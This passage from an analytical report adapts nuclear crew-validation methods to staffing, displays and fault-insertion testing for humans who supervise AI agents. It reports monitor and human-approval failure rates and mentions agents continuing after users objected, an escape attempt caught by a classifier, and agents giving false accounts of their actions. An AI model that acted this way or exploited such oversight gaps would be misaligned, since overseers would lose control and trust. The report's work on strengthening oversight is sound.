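| Reject a false statement to the police | Investigators may waste time or suspect the wrong person | The recipient's spam filter, which the company doesn't control | Yes |
| Investigate after a classifier blocks an escape attempt | Other agents with the same fault keep running | The classifier, which may miss the next attempt | Yes |
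| Correct an agent's summary of an internal meeting | A colleague reads a poor summary | The people who attended | No |

This method is cruder than a risk model because it gives no way to compare two important actions. It also depends on someone imagining the worst result, which is difficult for a system that people can use for almost anything. A company should expect to revise the list after each incident.

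### What each task requires

Suppose an overseer had been asked to approve the Philadelphia tip. A request that read "Submit form on a police website?" would at least have looked suspicious, but "Complete example task 14?" probably wouldn't have. To reject the tip for the right reason, the overseer would have needed to see the full message, the recipient's name and the agent's original instructions. They would also have needed the web page, to see that it contained no description for anyone to match.

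The NRC's task analysis is designed to find needs like these. It also distinguishes the time available for a task from the time needed to do it, which matters for AI because a message can't be recalled once it is sent. Before an agent submits a tip to the police, the overseer can review it for as long as the software makes the agent wait. After a false tip is sent, the overseer has to find it and warn the police before they act on it.

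| Draft criterion | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| For each type of approval, the company should list the information an overseer needs to judge the action, including information that could show the agent's account to be wrong. | A task analysis covering realistic harmful requests as well as harmless ones |
| The company should measure how long a careful review takes. If harm could occur before an overseer has time to respond, the software should hold the action until someone approves it. | Timed reviews of a range of requests, with the slowest reported separately |

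Article 14 requires the supplier to enable people to interpret a system's output correctly, which implies some analysis of this kind. It doesn't specify how to do the analysis or how much time a person should have.

### How many overseers

Suppose a company runs 200 agents. Each agent sends an average of 1.5 approval requests an hour, and an overseer takes 2 minutes to review each one.

- Requests: 200 × 1.5 = 300 an hour
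- Reviewing time: 300 × 2 minutes = 600 minutes, or 10 hours of work every hour
- Staff needed if everyone reviews without a pause: 10
- Staff needed if reviewing takes up 70% of their time: 10 ÷ 0.7 = 14.3, so 15

The 70% is an assumption that leaves time for handovers, notes and the occasional difficult case. These figures are for overseers on duty at one time. To cover every hour of the week with five shift rotations, as the NRC expects for licensed operators, the company would have to employ 75.

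The result depends heavily on the figure of 2 minutes per request. If one request in ten takes 20 minutes because the overseer has to investigate, the average rises to 3.8 minutes and the company needs 28 people on duty. A company that timed only simple requests would have little more than half the staff it needed.

Ordinary random variation in the requests isn't a serious problem for 15 people. If the agents make requests independently, a standard formula for queues (Erlang C) predicts that about 10% of requests would wait, for an average of 24 seconds. With 11 people, about 68% would wait, for an average of 2 minutes. With 10, the queue would tend to keep growing.

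Bursts are much harder to handle, because the agents don't always act independently. They may all run the same model and use the same tools. Suppose a website they all use changes its login page, and each agent immediately makes one extra request. The overseers then have 200 more requests to review, while the usual 5 a minute keep arriving.

| Overseers on duty | Requests they can review each minute | Time to clear the backlog |
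|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Never |
| 15 | 7.5 | 80 minutes |
| 20 | 10 | 40 minutes |
| 30 | 15 | 20 minutes |
| 50 | 25 | 10 minutes |

Fifteen people could clear the backlog in 10 minutes only by cutting each review from 2 minutes to 36 seconds. The main danger of a burst is that the people on duty will feel pressure to do this, even though the change that triggered the requests may have made some of them unusual.

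Calling in help takes time too. If another 15 people joined after 10 minutes, the backlog would last about 28 minutes. When a reactor's safety case relies on extra operators, the NRC requires the applicant to account for the time it takes to call them in.

AI companies can usually pause their agents and lose only the agents' output, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. Pausing an agent halfway through changing a database could do more harm, but for most work, pausing is safer than hurrying the overseers and much cheaper than keeping 50 people on duty for a rare event.

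| Draft criterion | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The company should set a minimum number of overseers for each shift, based on measured review times and the largest burst it expects. If fewer are on duty, it should reduce the number of agents running. | Records of requests per minute, including the worst periods, and a calculation like the one above |
| When requests exceed what the overseers can review, the software should hold the waiting actions. It should never approve an action because nobody answered in time. | A trial that floods the queue, and a comparison of review times in busy and quiet periods |

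The company would also have to consider whether overseers have too little to do, because one of the NRC's general goals is to minimise periods of too little work as well as too much. With 15 people on duty, each overseer reviews 20 requests an hour, or 160 in an eight-hour shift. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an overseer will see one roughly every six shifts and approve nearly everything else. Bainbridge's warning about people who watch for rare events applies here, and with more staff, each person would see harmful requests even less often.

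Articles 14 and 26 set no general staffing level and don't require a workload calculation. They come closest with a rule for AI systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

### The overseer's displays and controls

A person supervising an AI agent who sees only the agent's description of its next action has the same problem the Three Mile Island operators had with the relief-valve light. The description may be incomplete or wrong, so the display should also show the exact command or message, taken from the software that will carry it out.

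The four security incidents are an even closer match. According to the test's instructions, the models had no internet access, and a display that repeated this would have been wrong in every case. To show whether the models actually had access, the software would have to try to reach an outside address and report whether it succeeded.

Control rooms automatically indicate when a safety system is bypassed, and overseers also need an equivalent. In the UK tests, internet access was on while the usual security safeguards were off. There can be good reasons for each choice, but an overseer should be able to see the combination at a glance and ask whether the run should continue.

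| Draft criterion | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Before an overseer approves an action, the display should show the exact action and its destination, taken from the software that will carry it out. The agent's own explanation should appear separately. | Comparison of the display with system records, including cases where the agent's explanation is false |
| For each agent, the display should show whether its network access, monitoring and other safeguards are on, using a live check rather than the intended setting. | A trial in which testers secretly change each setting |
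| An overseer should be able to stop one agent or all of them with a control that doesn't depend on the agents' cooperation, and see confirmation that they have stopped. | A timed trial, including one with the normal display out of service |

Article 14 comes closest to the NRC's level of detail on the last of these, because it requires a stop button or a similar way to halt the system safely. It doesn't require the button to be independent of the system it stops. A company could also comply without telling the overseer whether an agent had started other programs that were still running.

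Finally, the NRC asks applicants to explain how staff will make temporary changes to the interface, such as changing the value at which an alarm sounds. AI overseers who receive too many alerts will want to raise the threshold, and may be right to do so. But if the day shift raises it during a burst of alerts and forgets to lower it, the night shift will see few alerts and assume that the agents are behaving well. The display should therefore show the current threshold, who changed it and when it will return to normal.

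## Validating the people who supervise AI systems

An AI overseer can have clear displays, enough colleagues and a working stop button, and still approve a harmful action. To find out how often this happens, a company needs its own version of the nuclear crew test. The example here is the invented company from the previous section, which has 15 overseers on duty, who review 300 requests an hour from 200 agents. About one request in 1,000 is harmful.

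### A crew test for overseers

The participants should be the people who do the job, working their normal shifts and using their usual screens. The software replays recorded requests at their original pace, including at least one burst. A tester who had no part in building the safeguards replaces a few of the requests with harmful ones, such as a false statement to a public authority or a command that would delete the wrong customer's data. The software doesn't carry out any of the requests, even those the overseer approves.

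As in a nuclear crew test, the company fixes the pass/fail criteria before anyone sees a result. These are invented:

| Measure | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Share of inserted faults caught | At least 90%, with 95% confidence |
| Time to stop | The last affected agent stops within 60 seconds of the first alert, in every trial |
| False stops | Overseers reject no more than 2% of harmless requests |

The third criterion limits false stops, because an overseer who rejected every request would catch every fault. Even a 2% false-stop rate is high when faults are rare. At 300 requests an hour, it means about six false stops an hour, compared with about one harmful request every three hours. Only about 4% of the overseers' stops would be correct, and colleagues who keep losing work to false stops will press the overseers to approve more.

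The second criterion has to measure the time until the agents have stopped, because pressing the button may not be enough to stop them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents, found that some agents completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react. In 25 of 42 incidents with less autonomous agents, the agent continued after the user objected.

### How many faults to insert

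The zero-failure formula used earlier for crews also gives the number of faults an overseer team must catch in a row to support a claim. The last two columns assume one fault per 1,000 requests and 7,200 requests a day.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Faults inserted, all caught | Requests reviewed | Days of normal work for the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers catch at least 50% | 5 | 5,000 | 1 |
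| At least 80% | 14 | 14,000 | 2 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 29,000 | 4 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 59,000 | 8 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 299,000 | 42 |

If the company allows one miss, it needs 46 faults instead of 29 to support the 90% claim. The faults also have to differ, since 29 copies of the same false tip would show only that people can spot that tip.

Replaying 59,000 requests at 2 minutes each would take about 1,970 hours, or roughly 49 working weeks for one person. The company can avoid most of that time by inserting the faults into the overseers' live work, which a nuclear plant can't do with real accidents. But the result applies only to the team as a whole. One overseer reviews 160 requests a shift and would need about 370 shifts to encounter 59 faults, so the company can't support a similar claim about any individual.

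### Why a fault-rich test misleads

A tester could finish much sooner by making one request in ten harmful, because the team would then see 59 harmful requests in about two hours. Unfortunately, people search differently when they expect to find something.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. Students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells when those cells were rarer. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average, even though they knew the proportion in advance. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases is a hundred times rarer than that. These experiments don't measure how often people supervising AI miss faults, but a test with many faults will probably overstate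 the share they would catch when faults are rare.

Adding reviewers may not help either. When Epping and colleagues combined seven people's judgments by majority vote, the group missed more of the rare cells than a typical individual did, because most individuals were wrong about those cells. A company that wants a second opinion on risky requests should therefore let either reviewer stop the action, and accept that more safe actions will be stopped.

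A field experiment in the same paper suggests a way round the problem. In it, 290 users of a medical labelling app sorted pictures of cells, 20% of which were cancerous. The app mixed in check pictures with known answers, told users whether they had got those right, and based its prizes on them. Users whose check pictures were 20% cancerous missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the real work. Those whose check pictures were half cancerous missed fewer but raised more false alarms. An overseer team might likewise stay more alert if the company kept inserting faults after the test. The test could then include extra faults and still be realistic, as long as the company never reduced the rate.

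### How well people catch errors now

The largest recent experiment had a discouraging result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a test environment. The agent asked for permission before running commands, and once per session the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

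The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An overseer in the invented company would reach 50 requests in two and a half hours.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own to protect, and the post doesn't report how often they or the check blocked harmless commands. But real users of the product approve 97% of such requests, which suggests many of them don't read closely either.

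Using both the testers and the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those (5%). They caught 15% of the commands that the check had blocked, so they did worse on the commands for which a human backup was most needed.

Another experiment gave people more time and a task they could study. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions.

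| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hidden defects fixed | 28 of 71 (39%) |
| Fixed by beginners, intermediate and advanced programmers | 17%, 39% and 57% |
| Easiest and hardest tasks | 75% and 8% fixed |
| High confidence (4 or 5 out of 5) after missing the defect | 34 of 43 |
| Average time when participants fixed the defect, and when they didn't | 10.8 and 5.8 minutes |

People missed most of the hidden defects even though faults were common in the test, with a hidden defect in a third of the tasks and an obvious one in another third. Their confidence gave almost no indication that they had missed something, so a company can't validate its overseers by asking them how sure they are. Scores also differed so much between the easiest and hardest tasks that a tester could produce nearly any score by choosing which faults to insert.

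Participants seemed to become more alert after an obvious failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The result still suggests that testers should spread faults out, because clustered faults may make overseers look better than they usually are.

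A good test also needs a comparison group. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 doctors hold 260 consultations with simulated patients. The doctors' three best guesses included the right diagnosis 74.6% of the time with an AI assistant and 62.3% without it. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion agreed with it 55.8% of the time. Doctors who couldn't see the suggestion gave the same wrong answer 38.8% of the time, and the difference wasn't statistically significant, so the 55.8% figure alone doesn't show blind trust. An overseer test could likewise hide the agent's explanation in some trials to measure how many errors the explanation causes.

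Training doesn't seem to stop AI errors from misleading people. NEJM Clinician describes a trial of 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Those given ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given advice without them.

None of these participants was a professional overseer with a defined job, a shift pattern and displays designed for oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that controlled studies in this field mostly use artificial checking tasks. The results are a good reason to test overseers, but we can't reliably use them to predict how overseers would perform.

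### An AI aid for reactor operators

*NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese research project's AI aid for digital reactor control rooms. The aid follows the plant's readings, finds the screens that a procedure requires, and uses a computer model of the operator to predict delays and errors. When it estimates that the risk is high, it can only make suggestions, which a person must approve.

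The researchers tested the aid on a simulator of a gas-cooled reactor, with three graduate students who followed shutdown procedures. They report that its predictions closely matched the students' timing and workload ratings, but they refer to six participants in their results section. They also report that each person took 20 to 40 minutes and that the sessions produced about three hours of data, but three people could have supplied two hours at most. *AutoGraph* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test by the same group with six students, the same session length and the same three-hour total, so some of the later paper's figures may come from that test.

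Under NUREG-0711, an aid like this would normally need a new crew test. The NRC asks for one when a modification may change people's tasks, alter the pace, complexity or workload of those tasks, or affect the interface in ways that may degrade performance. The published test would fall short of several criteria:

| NUREG-0711 criterion | The published test |
|---|---|
| Participants represent the plant's staff, such as licensed operators | Graduate students |
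| The test team is independent of the designers | The paper mentions no independent team |
| Scenarios cover a range of conditions, including some that provoke errors | One set of shutdown procedures |
| Participants train until their performance is stable | Training, but no reported check that performance had levelled off |
| The applicant sets pass/fail measures and their criteria | None reported |
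| The test procedure minimises bias | A reward for speed, which discourages checking |

The students also marked each step on a card before and after doing it. According to the paper, this eliminated skipped steps, so the test couldn't show whether the aid prevents them.

The biggest gap is that the results include no case in which the aid gave bad advice and someone had to reject it. The researchers say the aid preserves human authority, but they tested how well it predicts people, not whether it preserves that authority. It was an early prototype, and nobody proposed to license it on this evidence. A reviewer would still want to see operators reject a plausible but wrong suggestion before relying on their approval as a safeguard.

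### What nuclear reviewers can count on

A crew test is worth running in a nuclear plant because four conditions that support it stay in place. AI companies only partly meet some of these conditions.

The first is a stable design. The NRC can require the finished control room to match the one that passed, and the room then changes slowly. AI products can change before the test results are out. Anthropic's article includes a comparison with OpenAI's coding agent, but according to a footnote, OpenAI had released a new version of the tested feature the week before. Cusacovich and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their assistant unchanged for the whole study, which is harder for a company whose customers are waiting for the next model.

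AI companies may be able to test their overseers more realistically than nuclear plants can. A nuclear simulator imitates a plant, while an AI company can run the overseers' actual software on real past requests. But if an overseer asks the agent a question, such as why it wants to delete a file, the test needs a live agent to respond, and that agent may behave differently in each run. Testers also have to confirm that the agent can't reach any outside system, since a configuration mistake that allowed such access caused the security incidents described in the previous section.

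Nobody licenses AI overseers, but the experiments give some idea of what a qualification should cover. In the programming study, people with more skill in the language fixed more defects, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a similar pattern in an experiment with 27 radiologists. When the AI suggested a wrong rating, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced ones. Overseers should therefore know the work they supervise, but a company would be unwise to rely on expertise alone.

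The last condition is a regulator that can refuse permission to operate. An applicant whose crew fails a test has to fix the problem before it can run the plant, whereas a company that tests the people who supervise its AI systems for its own purposes can change the pass criterion instead.

### When to repeat the test

If models change every few months, repeating everything for each one may seem impossible. The NRC's rule for modifications offers a more manageable approach, because it depends on what the change does to people's work. An overseer's company might apply it like this:

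| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Corrected spelling on a help page | Nothing |
| New approval screen or alert threshold | The full test, including time to stop |
| New tool for the agents | Task analysis, then a test with faults that the tool makes possible |
| New model with the same tools and screens | Measurement of request rates and review times, then a new set of inserted faults |

The last row is included because a small change in a model can alter the overseer's job even when the screen stays the same. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. If the invented company's reviewing load rose in the same proportion, it would need 19 overseers on duty instead of 15.

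Passes with the old model don't count towards a claim about the new one, for the same reason that a nuclear applicant can't pool results from before and after a redesign. If the model changed every three months, supporting a 95% claim would take about eight days of each period, and supporting a 99% claim would take about six weeks.

Overseers become harder to validate as models improve. If one in 10,000 of the next model's requests were harmful, the team would need 82 days to encounter 59 faults, and by then the company would nearly be ready to replace the model. The overseers would probably also miss a larger share of the faults because they would see so few. The company would have to keep inserting faults at well above the natural rate for as long as it relied on the overseers.

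### Who could act as reviewer

No regulator requires the overseer test described here, so a company that wants an outside check has to arrange one itself. It could pay an independent auditor to run the test.

Such an auditor would be more like a nuclear applicant's own validation team than like the NRC. The auditor can report a failure but can't keep the product off the market, and the company can hire a different auditor next year. Still, the auditor could help a lot by choosing the inserted faults without telling the company, timing them, and keeping the original records, since these are the steps a company could most easily use to make its own results look better.

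The US government has some of the necessary skills. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements in May to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. In June an executive order set up a framework for officials to examine the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, though Newsday (2026) reports that participation is voluntary for developers. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) adds that the order doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models. Both arrangements concern the models, and neither report mentions the people who supervise them. A month would be long enough to run the invented company's 95% test, but not its 99% test.

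European authorities will have stronger powers once the AI Act's oversight duties apply. Until then, large customers may be best able to refuse AI systems that people haven't shown they can supervise. A bank, for example, can make it a condition of purchase that the people overseeing the system pass a test, and it could run the test with its own staff.

### Is human oversight worth the investment?

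One answer is that companies should spend the money on automated checks and on limiting what agents can do. People in Anthropic's experiment caught about one dangerous command in seven, and got worse as they became tired or bored. The automated check performed equally well throughout a session. Limiting what agents can do reduces the harm from a dangerous command that a supervisor misses. This fits nuclear practice, where the best plants need little or nothing from their operators in an accident. On this view, an approval request that nearly everyone grants is worse than useless, because a company can point to it as a safeguard.

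*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They argue that people oversee agents badly because companies have designed the job badly, and that long use of AI weakens the skills that oversight requires. They want developers to build pauses and better displays into their products, and employers to rotate staff, train them to recognise fatigue and give them practice in the underlying work. They also doubt that testing can replace human oversight, because nobody can list in advance everything a flexible agent might do.

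Anthropic's automated check missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the main experiment. In a separate exercise, it still missed 7% of attacks designed by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. This leaves people to handle the awkward cases, an arrangement Bainbridge warned about in 1983.

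The evidence mostly counts against oversight in which a person approves a long stream of small, similar requests. Anthropic's data suggest that people engage more with larger decisions. Its users reject 3% of requests to run a command, but 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. A rejection may only reflect a difference of taste, so this doesn't prove that users catch dangerous plans more often than dangerous commands. It does suggest that a company should look first at having people review larger decisions.

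A sensible company would let software handle the routine requests and claim no safety credit for human approval of them. It would focus its training, staffing and testing on the few decisions assigned to a person in its safety case. If overseers fail the test for one of those decisions, the company should limit what the agent can do until they pass, or redesign the safeguard so it no longer depends on them.
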